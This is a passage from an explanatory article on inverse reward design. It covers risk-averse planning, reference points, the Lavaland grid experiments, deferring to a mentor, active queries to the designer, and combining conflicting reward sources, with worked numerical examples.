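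Brown and colleagues balance the two concerns by maximising λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR. In the top row, the lava route scores 3λ − 8, so Rob crosses if λ is above 2/3. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that considers only the worst cases may never merge onto a busy motorway. The right λ depends on the job, since a vacuum cleaner that misjudges a strange floor pattern does less harm than a car that misjudges a strange object on the road.

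In one test, a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines without knowing how much damage neglect would do. With λ = 1, which means maximising expected reward, it never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. The factory did only slightly worse on average with λ = 0, and the worst 1% of outcomes were much less bad.

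Their method needs a list of all states and the probabilities of moving between them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended it to robots that move continuously and learn by trial and error. After each batch of trials, they score the same trajectories under every candidate reward and find the candidates under which the robot does worst. In the next update, these candidates get a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) and the others get λ. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the weights are 5.5 and 0.5.

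Caution can make a robot do more of its task. In one experiment by Javed and colleagues, a simulated robot had to learn to pick up litter and keep out of a grey border from three comparisons between demonstrations. The comparisons did not show whether being in the white area inside the border was good in itself. A robot that planned with the mean reward picked up 1.6 pieces per run, because that reward valued white ground about as much as litter. The cautious robot picked up 8.4. Many candidate rewards gave white ground a negative weight, so simply staying there would have scored badly under them. These results are for the best λ, and training could become unstable when λ was close to zero.

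*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also makes training more cautious by weakening updates where the designed reward is likely to be far from the true one.

### Choosing a reference point

Every rule in the table except expected reward depends on what counts as zero. Suppose Rob picks the route with the better worst case. If he scores both routes relative to the dirt route, the dirt route always scores 0 and the lava route scores either 4 or −2, so he stays on the dirt. If he scores them relative to the lava route, the lava route always scores 0 and the dirt route scores either −4 or 2, so he takes the lava route.

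The map and Alice's wishes haven't changed. Under a worst-case rule, Rob picks the reference plan unless some other plan scores higher than it under every candidate reward, so his choice can depend on which plan is the reference. If he maximizes expected reward instead, his choice stays the same, because the lava route is 1 point better on average whichever way he subtracts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

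- **The initial state.** Rob sets the features of his starting cell to zero. If he is very unsure about everything else, he tends to stay where he is.
- **The average features in the design environment.** Rob compares each plan with what he would have collected there by following Alice's reward, so when in doubt he looks for something similar.
- **The log normaliser.** For each candidate w, Rob subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), summed over all trajectories on the new map. This favours plans that do fairly well compared with the alternatives under every candidate.

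We can apply these to the two routes. In the design environment, Alice's reward led Rob to cross four dirt cells, so his reference there is −4. We also assume he starts on dirt.

| Reference point | Worst case for the dirt route | Worst case for the lava route | Rob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −8 | Dirt |
| Initial state, subtracted from each cell | 0 | −5 | Dirt |
| Features in the design environment | −2 | −4 | Dirt |
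| Log normaliser | −4.0 | −2.1 | Lava |

With the log normaliser, Rob takes the lava route because he compares the possible mistakes. He would lose 4 points by avoiding harmless lava but only 2 by crossing harmful lava. If harmful lava were worth −100, he would choose the dirt route here too.

The average features worked best in the comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They think this was because the new maps resembled the design maps, so Rob could usually find a route like the ones he already knew. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

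Brown and colleagues found a similar effect with a robot that had seen one demonstration, in which the demonstrator stayed on white cells and avoided red ones. With λ = 0 and no reference point, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When they measured the robot's reward relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red cells entirely.

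### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method on random grid maps they call Lavaland. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The new maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how often Rob's route touched lava when he followed the designed reward literally and when he combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

In the side-effect condition, Rob had a feature for each terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the designed reward at random. The reward-hacking condition used the two sensors that give different readings for lava. In both conditions, Rob entered the lava less often when he used inverse reward design than when he took the designed reward literally. With two sensors, he went to a target that both detected.

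These conditions are generous to Rob, because his features make it obvious that lava is something new. In the other two, he saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had no measure of lava at all. She could turn this into a reward in two ways:

- **From raw observations.** She takes 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear formula that predicts their values from the 50 numbers.
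- **From a classifier.** She trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the values to the labels.

The results with raw observations were much like those with a feature for each terrain. Many linear formulas fit dirt, grass and the target equally well but give lava different scores, so lava's worst-case score is low.

The classifier's tendency to mistake lava for the target hurt both agents. If it mislabelled one lava cell in ten, a map with ten lava cells would contain at least one false target 65% of the time, and the literal agent would head for it. Inverse reward design was also difficult because Rob's candidate rewards were linear in the raw numbers, but the behaviour he had to explain came from a reward based on labels. He therefore had to find a formula that approximated the labels and work out how uncertain that formula was.

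These experiments used simulated designers and small maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared planning rules and reference points on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before running the full experiment, so the results for those conditions may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

### A robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea on a more realistic robot, a wheeled vehicle in a simulated village, using demonstrations instead of a written reward. A person steered the vehicle almost entirely along asphalt in an area without mud, and the vehicle then had to drive in an area with mud.

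A standard IRL method left the weight of mud at its starting value of 0, higher than the −0.3 it learned for grass. Ellis and colleagues instead computed a posterior over 64 rewards, in which each terrain could be worth −2, −1, 0 or 1. They tried a nearly uniform prior and one that encoded a preference among the terrains. The table gives the share of each drive spent in mud and the path length, averaged over five runs.

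| Drive | Standard IRL | Posterior, uniform prior | Posterior, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, length 327 | 21%, length 336 | 6%, length 343 |
| 2 | 17%, length 267 | 0%, length 436 | 0%, length 431 |
| 3 | 90%, length 465 | 0%, length 455 | 0%, length 493 |

On the second drive, staying out of the mud made the path about 60% longer. On the other two, it cost little or nothing.

This is weaker evidence for risk-averse planning than it seems. Under the rule Ellis and colleagues describe, the robot uses the lowest candidate weight for a terrain if its uncertainty is at least 99% of the maximum, and otherwise uses the mean. Its uncertainty about mud was 98% of the maximum with the uniform prior and 80% with the informed one, so it used the mean both times. The four candidate weights average −0.5, while the robot was almost certain that asphalt's weight was 1. It probably avoided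 mud largely because the researchers had included more bad weights than good ones.

### The pot of gold

In Lavaland, the researchers counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold". Suppose Rob thinks there is a 90% chance that an unfamiliar shiny cell is worth 50 points and a 10% chance that it is worth −6. A worst-case planner treats the cell exactly like lava, even if the chance of 50 points rises to 99.9%.

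Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this "blindness to success". This small study compared four cautious planners on 12-by-12 grids with a simulated designer. Two planners scored each cell by the worst of its sampled rewards, one using 10 samples and the other 100. The other two used the cell's mean reward minus its variance, with the variance multiplied by 1 in one planner and by 100 in the other. Multiplying by 1 gave the best balance between reward and certainty. While the reward was still uncertain, all four planners gave up a good deal of reward for safety, and in one example two of them stayed close to the start.

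A variance penalty can lead to choices that make no sense under any candidate. The lava route has a mean of −5 and a variance of 9, so with a multiplier of 100 it scores −905. Rob would then cross 900 dirt cells, losing 900 points for certain, to avoid a route on which he can't lose more than 8. Liampas notes that, in the extreme, an agent like this might choose an action it knows to be harmful because everything useful is uncertain.

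CVaR is more sensible here. With λ = 0.5, the shiny cell scores 0.5 × 44.4 + 0.5 × (−6) = 19.2, and Rob goes to it. But this works only because we gave him a prior that favours gold. Alice's reward provides no evidence about gold, and a planning rule can't supply it.

One can also defend the cautious robot. If Rob passes a pot of gold, he can often return for it once he knows what it is, but he can't recover from entering the lava. This suggests he should be most careful about steps he can't undo.

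### Pausing before a step that cannot be undone

Krasheninnikov and colleagues build this into an agent that expects to learn more about its reward. For each possible action, it estimates how much it would lose the ability to achieve, averaged over the candidate rewards r:

Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

Q_r(s, a) is the total reward the agent can still collect under r if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q_r(s, nothing) is the same total if the agent first does nothing for one step. The formula counts only losses, so a gain under one reward can't make up for a loss under another.

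An earlier method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a similar penalty from the reward, which discourages any plan that will have a large impact at some point. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent picks its next action, choosing the one with the highest Q(s, a) − c × Impact(s, a), where c sets the penalty's strength. The agent can therefore start on a plan with a large impact and stop just before the step that closes off other options.

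They illustrate this in their simulated kitchen, where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. None of these steps can be reversed. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want cake or toast, and the right one is worth 1 point. Ignoring small losses from delay, the agent loses nothing by making dough, because it needs dough for both. Baking the cake has an expected value of 0.5, but half the time it destroys the option of making toast worth 1 point, so its impact is also 0.5. With c = 1, baking scores 0 and waiting scores 0.5. The agent therefore makes the dough and stops until it knows more.

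In the same way, Rob could walk up to the pot of gold and stop before touching it. To do this, he would need candidate rewards that include the possible harm, he would have to know which steps are irreversible, and waiting would have to be safe. The formula treats doing nothing as the harmless baseline, which is a more reasonable assumption in a kitchen than in the fast lane of a motorway. If nobody ever tells the agent what the owner wants, it will leave the dough on the counter.

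### Handing the decision to a mentor

Another way out of the deadlock is to let someone else act. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. This agent is uncertain about the world as a whole, including which rewards it will receive, and it has no designed reward to interpret. But its planning rule is close to Rob's. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

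The agent also estimates how well the mentor would do, using a randomly drawn model of the world and of the mentor. If that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

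They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof covers a broad class of events, none of which the designers have to describe in advance. For each event, the agent's models include a twin of the real world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, every observation fits the twin as well as it fits the real world. If the agent still considers the twin when planning, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

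The required level of pessimism can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most (1 − the share of the posterior covered) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, the agent has to cover 99.999999% of its posterior to guarantee a failure rate below 1%. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world is among the models, and their agent requires far too much computation to run unless the set of models is very simple.

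Their guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so this agent would wait for its mentor to cause a new good event first. Once the mentor has shown that an action is safe, the agent can take it more often than the mentor does. In one example, a mentor flips a coin at each step to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

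*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains why a learner might need a mentor. Most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is safe only if every mistake can be repaired. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as its mentor, even when some errors are irreparable, and gradually learns to manage alone. To avoid asking too often, it has to recognise accurately which situations are unfamiliar. Mistaking an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one is more dangerous than asking unnecessarily, because a robot that takes ice for dirt will not ask for help.

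## Asking the designer

On the map with two routes to the target, Rob can expect a reward of −4 if he asks Alice about the lava before he sets off. If he doesn't ask, he can expect −5 by maximising expected reward, or get −6 by planning for the worst case. Asking therefore improves his expected reward by 1 point in the first case and 2 in the second, and he should ask if the burden on Alice, measured in the same points, is smaller than that gain.

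A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what Rob does. Suppose lava were worth either 0 or −3. The lava route would then score −2 or −5, both better than the dirt route's −6, so he would cross the lava whatever Alice said. Her answer also has to be reliable. If she is right 80% of the time, an expected-reward planner can expect −4.6, and the question is worth only 0.4 points. If she is right two thirds of the time or less, heeding her warning would do no better than ignoring it, so this planner has no reason to ask. The same answer can be useful on more than one map. If Rob will meet a hundred maps like this one, a reliable answer is worth 100 points to the expected-reward planner.

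### Choosing between two poor rewards

An agent can learn from a finished reward which behaviour Alice liked best in the design environment, but not how she ranks the others. In the flight example, she stopped revising her reward once the agent picked the $7 nonstop flight. She would also pay $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight), but the agent never wrongly picked one during testing, so she forgot to penalise them. The agent then buys a cheap red-eye when given a new set of flights.

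The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* has the agent offer Alice a choice between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She likes both flights less than the $7 one, so her finished reward could not show which of the two she prefers. She chooses the reward that leads to the $8 flight, and the agent infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

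A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of five rewards gives one of five possible answers. If she compares them two at a time, the agent can eventually learn her whole ranking, which is one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possibilities. Questions with fewer options also make the posterior easier to compute, because the normalising constant covers only the rewards on offer.

To choose a question, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

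information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what Alice will choose. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, averaged over the posterior.

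Suppose Rob offers Alice one reward that leads him across the lava and another that keeps him on the dirt. With β = 1, she picks the lava-route reward 98% of the time if lava is harmless and 12% of the time if it is harmful. Rob therefore expects her to pick it 55% of the time, and the first term is 0.99 bits. The second term is the average of 0.13 and 0.53 bits, or 0.33 bits. The gain is 0.66 bits, about two thirds of what he needs to find out whether lava is harmful.

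If both rewards keep him on the dirt, Alice has no reason to prefer either, so she is equally likely to pick either one, whatever she thinks of lava. Both terms are 1, so the gain is zero. An agent that only looked for unpredictable answers would choose this useless question over the good one.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* describes two kinds of queries. In a discrete query, the designer picks from a short list of rewards. In a feature query, she sets the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixes the rest. She could do this by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. The agent chooses the fixed weights to make her answer as informative as possible.

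There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so the agent builds its list greedily. It starts with a random reward and repeatedly adds whichever one increases the information gain most. This takes about 500 calculations.

### Tests with simulated designers

The researchers tested these questions in two settings. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10×10 grid with 20 objects that were either "hot" (worth approaching) or "cold" (best avoided). Most tests used a million candidate rewards and 20 questions, and a program answered in place of the designer. The agent then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments.

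In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, the researchers compared short random lists with full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from every possible reward. Full inverse reward design did better on the first question, but short lists led to lower regret after as few as five questions. In another test, greedily chosen lists clearly beat random ones and did as well as the best lists from a search over 10,000 random questions. Questions about linear rewards were enough to learn a quadratic true reward, provided the candidates included quadratic rewards.

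The simulated designer answered long lists as reliably as short ones, which a person probably wouldn't. Practitioners struggled even with two options when Muslimani and colleagues showed them pairs of written rewards. An agent should therefore show Alice the behaviour each reward produces, not just the numbers.

Information gain is also an imperfect measure of how useful a question is. It counts anything the agent might learn about the true reward, including whether lava is worth 0 or −3 when Rob would cross it either way. And the agent can't learn about lava from any of these questions if the environment it asks about contains no lava.

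### Proposing a new environment

He and Dragan have the agent choose an environment instead of a list of rewards. It shows the designer a situation where her current reward may fail, and she revises the reward. They describe this as a decision problem of its own:

- The state consists of the environments the designer has worked on so far and her true reward, which the agent can't see.
- The agent's action is to add an environment.
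- The agent then observes the reward she writes for it.
- The objective is to collect as much true reward as possible in the environments the agent meets after release.

The agent can't optimise this objective directly, because it doesn't know which environments it will meet. It instead looks one step ahead and picks the environment M with the highest value of

H(w | rewards so far) − E[H(w | rewards so far and a new one for M)].

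This is again information gain, now measured as the expected fall in uncertainty about the true weights w. To save computation, He and Dragan assume at this step that the designer will reply with exactly her true reward.

In their test task, the simulated car has to merge into the leftmost lane. Varying the starting positions of two other vehicles and two traffic cones gives about 274,000 possible environments for the design phase. At each step, the agent chose by comparing a random sample of them. He and Dragan also tried choosing environments at random and choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the agent's choices led to significantly lower regret than either alternative.

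The most useful environments often looked easy. In one, the road had only two other vehicles, but the current reward made the car crash. Crowded roads tended to resemble each other, and the designer had often already dealt with their problems.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards for the driving they preferred. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then went through four rounds of design with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Faults were fewest when the agent chose the environments. Its choices also turned up near misses that the experts rated as bad driving but that a search for rule violations alone would not have caught.

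This approach could alert Alice to lava before Rob meets it, but only if some maps in the pool contain lava. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the pool covers everything the agent will meet later.

Liampas tries to avoid this problem by taking the environments from actual use. The agent plans cautiously, stores the environments it encounters, and asks about them in batches. For each batch, it shows the designer one list of rewards, and she picks the best reward for each environment separately. In simulation, asking about a single environment brought the agent close to optimal behaviour after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the true reward. With batches of ten environments, it fully identified the true reward after ten answers, or after about 40 when each batch introduced new features.

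This reduces the number of lists, but the designer still has to answer for each environment. Liampas also tried letting her give one answer for a whole batch, but the posterior did not converge on any reward. A reward can be the best on the list for one map and the worst for another, so a single answer gives little information about either.

### Asking real people

Recent studies with people mostly use questions about trajectories, not rewards. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and the question together. It draws varied candidate rewards from the posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats this in different imagined environments, for example with gravel in place of grass, and asks about the most informative pair overall.

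The experiment compared the method with two others, and 25 people answered six questions for each of two tasks. One of the other methods used random trajectories in random environments. The other used slight variations of the trajectory that was best under the robot's current reward estimate, in a fixed environment. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

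| Task | CRED | Random trajectories | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a cluttered table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Choosing a delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other differences from CRED were. Participants also rated CRED's questions 6 out of 7 for ease, against 4.5 for random trajectories. This fits a prediction in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that people would find a trajectory easier to judge if it is the best one for some reward.

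It also helps if the robot names what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm carrying a mug by guiding it with their hands. The robot had learned too little about one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. It asked for demonstrations either without comment, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was at fault. The learned reward improved on average only when the robot named the feature.

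Much of that improvement came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it could assume that people were attending to it and give that part of the demonstration more weight. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Five people preferred to hear the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

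A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features and starts afresh on poorly taught ones, so questions about the poorly taught features are the most informative. With 12 people and ten questions per task, this approach led to significantly better rewards. Naming the feature did too, and combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Choosing between trajectories took far less physical effort than guiding the arm, though overall workload did not differ significantly.

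Naming a feature may lead people to ignore everything else. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the question again as the robot becomes more certain.

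In all three studies, the researchers told participants what to want, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop, so that they could measure the result against a known reward. Someone with only a vague idea of what she wants would presumably answer less consistently. In both robot-arm studies, the system also received the correct name of the poorly taught feature, so it did not have to detect it. For a written reward, Rob could start from his list of features that never varied in the design environments.

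### Choosing what to ask

Rob can sometimes ask about lava without a map. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose asking about invented outcomes, such as whether Alice would prefer a route with six dirt cells or one with two dirt cells and a lava cell. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining range of possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But the method treats every answer as certain, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

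| Question | What the designer does | Can it compare two poor behaviours? | What Rob needs to ask about lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reward is better? | Watches what each one produces | Yes | A map where the two behaviours cross different amounts of lava |
| What should this weight be? | Adjusts it and watches the result | Yes | A map where the lava weight affects the route |
| What reward suits this new map? | Writes or revises a whole reward | No | A pool of maps that includes lava |
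| Which trajectory is better? | Watches two recordings | Yes | A map, real or imagined, with lava |
| Which invented outcome is better? | Compares two sets of measurements | Yes | A feature that counts lava |

The tests suggest starting with broad questions and moving to narrow ones. Revising a reward for a new map takes the most effort, but it can settle many weights at once, and designers do it anyway. Comparisons are better for resolving the remaining doubts, especially about behaviours that are never the best option. Alice can take her time answering during design, but once Rob is in use, he needs a cautious plan to follow until she replies.

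All these methods compute information gain from the agent's candidate rewards, so if none of those rewards includes a feature, the expected gain from asking about it is zero. If Rob's sensors label ice as dirt, he may even stop asking altogether, because he is sure of everything he can represent.

People have to fill this gap. Before asking about weights, Shi and Knox have the designer list her objectives and say why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" turn out to be ways of saving time. The exercise may also bring up aims she had not mentioned. She then looks for a way to measure each aim. Shi and Knox have not tested this method with users. Showing the designer a full scene can also help, since she may notice the ice even if the robot has no feature for it. Open questions in ordinary words, like those a language model can ask about an unclear instruction,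 also let her give an answer that nobody listed in advance.

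## Combining several rewards and other evidence

By the time Alice has revised her reward and answered a few questions, Rob has several pieces of evidence about what she wants. They are easiest to combine if she writes a separate reward for each design environment. Designers usually look for one reward that works everywhere, but a change that corrects the behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer deals with one environment at a time, and the robot multiplies the probabilities from the designer model:

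P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ),

where w̃ᵢ is the reward she wrote for environment Mᵢ.

On Alice's first map, which has a dirt path and a grass path, her reward raised the probability that grass is worth −3 to 88%. Suppose that on a second map, Rob can cross either four dirt cells or one lava cell, and Alice writes a reward that keeps him on the dirt. She would write such a reward 88% of the time if lava is worth −6, but only 2% of the time if it is worth 0. The probability that lava is worth −6 therefore rises from 50% to 98%, and the probability that she minds both grass and lava is 0.88 × 0.98, or about 86%.

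Her two rewards may look contradictory, because she might leave lava at 0 on the first map and grass at 0 on the second. This isn't a problem, because the designer model depends only on what each reward makes Rob do on the map it was designed for.

The product is valid only if Alice writes each reward from scratch, based on its map and what she wants. If she pastes the first reward into a second, similar map without checking what it does there, Rob will count the same evidence twice, and his probability that she minds grass will rise from 88% to 98%.

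In He and Dragan's method, the designer can either write a reward for the new environment alone or revise the old one to work in every environment so far. If the designer revises the old reward, the update treats each revision as independent evidence about all those environments. After four rounds, the update has counted the first environment four times, so the posterior is probably too narrow.

### Testing separate design

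*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* reports two studies with people recruited online. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set reward weights for a grid world, once for each of five design environments separately and once for all five together. Participants saw the path that a hidden true reward would produce and tried to find a reward that produced the same path. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new grids. For separate design, the robot planned with the posterior mean.

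In the second study, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The weights covered the arm's distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Part of this advantage could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from designing them separately. The researchers therefore applied the same inference to the single reward that participants had written for all five environments. This lowered the single reward's regret on the grids, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

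In the grid study, all participants did the separate design first. The researchers think practice may have slightly helped the joint design, though tiredness could have hurt it. They balanced the order in the arm study and found the same advantages, so order is unlikely to explain them. A more serious limitation is that participants copied behaviour they had been shown. A real designer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and may decide differently from one environment to the next.

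Three further studies, with 80 participants each, varied the grids to find out when separate design helps:

| What the researchers varied | Where separate design helped most | Where the advantage shrank or vanished |
|---|---|---|
| How many rewards produce the right path on each grid | Many | Few: the difference in regret was no longer significant |
| How many of the five terrains appear on each grid | Three or four | Two or all five: the methods did about equally well |
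| Number of grids | Five | Three, seven or nine: no significant saving in time, though regret and ease were still better |

Designing a separate reward for each environment is most useful when each environment is easy but a reward that suits all of them is hard to find. With only two terrains per grid, the trade-offs are easy whether or not the work is divided. When every grid has all five, dividing the work doesn't make it simpler, because the designer still has to balance every weight each time.

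Grids where few rewards work are harder for the designer, but a reward that succeeds on one gives more information about the true reward. Regret on new grids was also lower when rewards were designed on these grids.

### Adding demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

Rob can multiply in any kind of evidence for which he has a model of the person's choice. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts the agent. It trains a neural network to approximate the resulting posterior. Scores are scaled so that a policy trained on the true reward gets 100 and a random one gets 0. On a grid with a cliff, all four kinds of simulated feedback together led to a score of 100, compared with 84 for the best single kind. But in Lunar Lander, all four together led to a lower score (94) than demonstrations alone (116).

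A simpler approach is to learn a reward from each kind of feedback and average the results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six kinds of feedback. For one simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind, but for a walking robot it did no better than a typical one. Baur and colleagues found that averaging scored only 55 on the cliff grid. Rewards learned separately can have different scales, so one may dominate the average just because its values are larger.

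Baur and colleagues also tested the combined method when the model of one source was wrong, for example by making the simulated person's comparisons noisier than the model assumed. On the two grids they highlight, the method kept at least 90% of its performance when the model of comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, but only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other when the model of demonstrations was wrong. Each run had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. But a demonstration contains a choice at every step, so it can outweigh all the other evidence if the model overestimates its reliability. Each percentage comes from ten runs and is quite uncertain.

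### When the sources contradict each other

Extra noise is a mild error, because the evidence still points roughly towards the true reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a worse case, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. An agent that trusts her words and one that trusts her habits will confidently disagree about what she wants, so at least one of them has a bad model of her.

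We can see what multiplication does here with an assistant choosing among the four flights from earlier ($1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one). Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually bought cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The first reward gives the flights scores of −82, −47, −24 and −18, so the assistant would book the $9 flight. The second gives −18, −23, −56 and −82, so it would book the $1 flight.

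Weights between these can make either of the other two flights best. With weights of −5 and −5, the four flights score −50, −35, −40 and −50, so the $2 flight is best. With −3 and −7, they score −66, −41, −32 and −34, so the $6 flight is best. An assistant that used only the two stated rewards would never consider either of these flights.

Suppose we treat Alice's words as a choice of the $9 flight and her habits as a choice of the $1 flight, with β = 1 for both. Starting from equal odds on four candidates, multiplication gives:

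| Weights per dollar and per hour | Best flight | Chance of choosing the $9 flight | Chance of choosing the $1 flight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −9 | $9 | 99.8% | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | almost 0% |
| −3, −7 | $6 | 12% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.2% |
| −5, −5 | $2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.8% |
| −9, −1 | $1 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 99.3% | almost 0% |

The assistant is now almost certain that Alice wants the $2 flight, though neither source suggested it. Even under the most probable candidate, the chance of seeing both choices was about one in 11 trillion. Rescaling the posterior to sum to one hides how small that chance was, because it keeps only the candidates' probabilities relative to each other.

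### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should become less certain. They want a posterior it can use both to ask questions and to act without closing off options, and they set four requirements for it:

- Each source may have got a few weights wrong, so every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other should remain possible.
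- Intermediate trade-offs should also remain possible. Alice's words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her and her habits imply 11 cents, so the truth may lie anywhere between.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the candidates should lead to it too. Otherwise a household robot might ask whether to use soap when nobody disputes it.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

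Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), treats the two rewards as if they were correct for two different tasks, and looks for single rewards that would explain a mixture of the resulting behaviours. It generates each candidate as follows:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, follow the first reward with probability b and otherwise the second.
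3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the one reward that best explains the whole set, as if a single person had produced it.
4. Keep that reward as a candidate, and start again with a new b.

The reward from step 3 leads to the same average features as the simulated trajectories. If the agent would bake exactly one cake when following either source, it also does so when following any candidate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that, if the agent plans with the same degree of randomness as step 3 assumes, following any candidate earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources, though this may still be little if both sources are bad.

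MIRD meets the last two requirements but not the first two, and it also misses the middle flights. If half the simulated trips use the $1 flight and half use the $9 flight, step 3 has to find a reward that explains choosing both extremes and nothing in between. Dollars and hours add up to 10 for each extreme flight, but only to 7 and 8 for the middle ones. The reward that best explains the trips therefore gives both features a positive weight, as if Alice enjoyed high prices and long journeys.

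A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates trajectories from every combination of the two sources' weights. This adds the pairs (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which both lead to the $2 flight. If half the trips use the $2 flight and half the $9 flight, they average $5.50 and three hours. In Step 3, weights of about −0.2 and −0.4 fit these averages, and they make the $6 flight the best choice. MIRD-IF can take a lot of computation, because two sources that disagree about 20 weights have more than a million combinations, and each candidate needs its own round of inverse reinforcement learning.

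### Comparing the methods

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods. The table adds the flights that each could lead the assistant to book.

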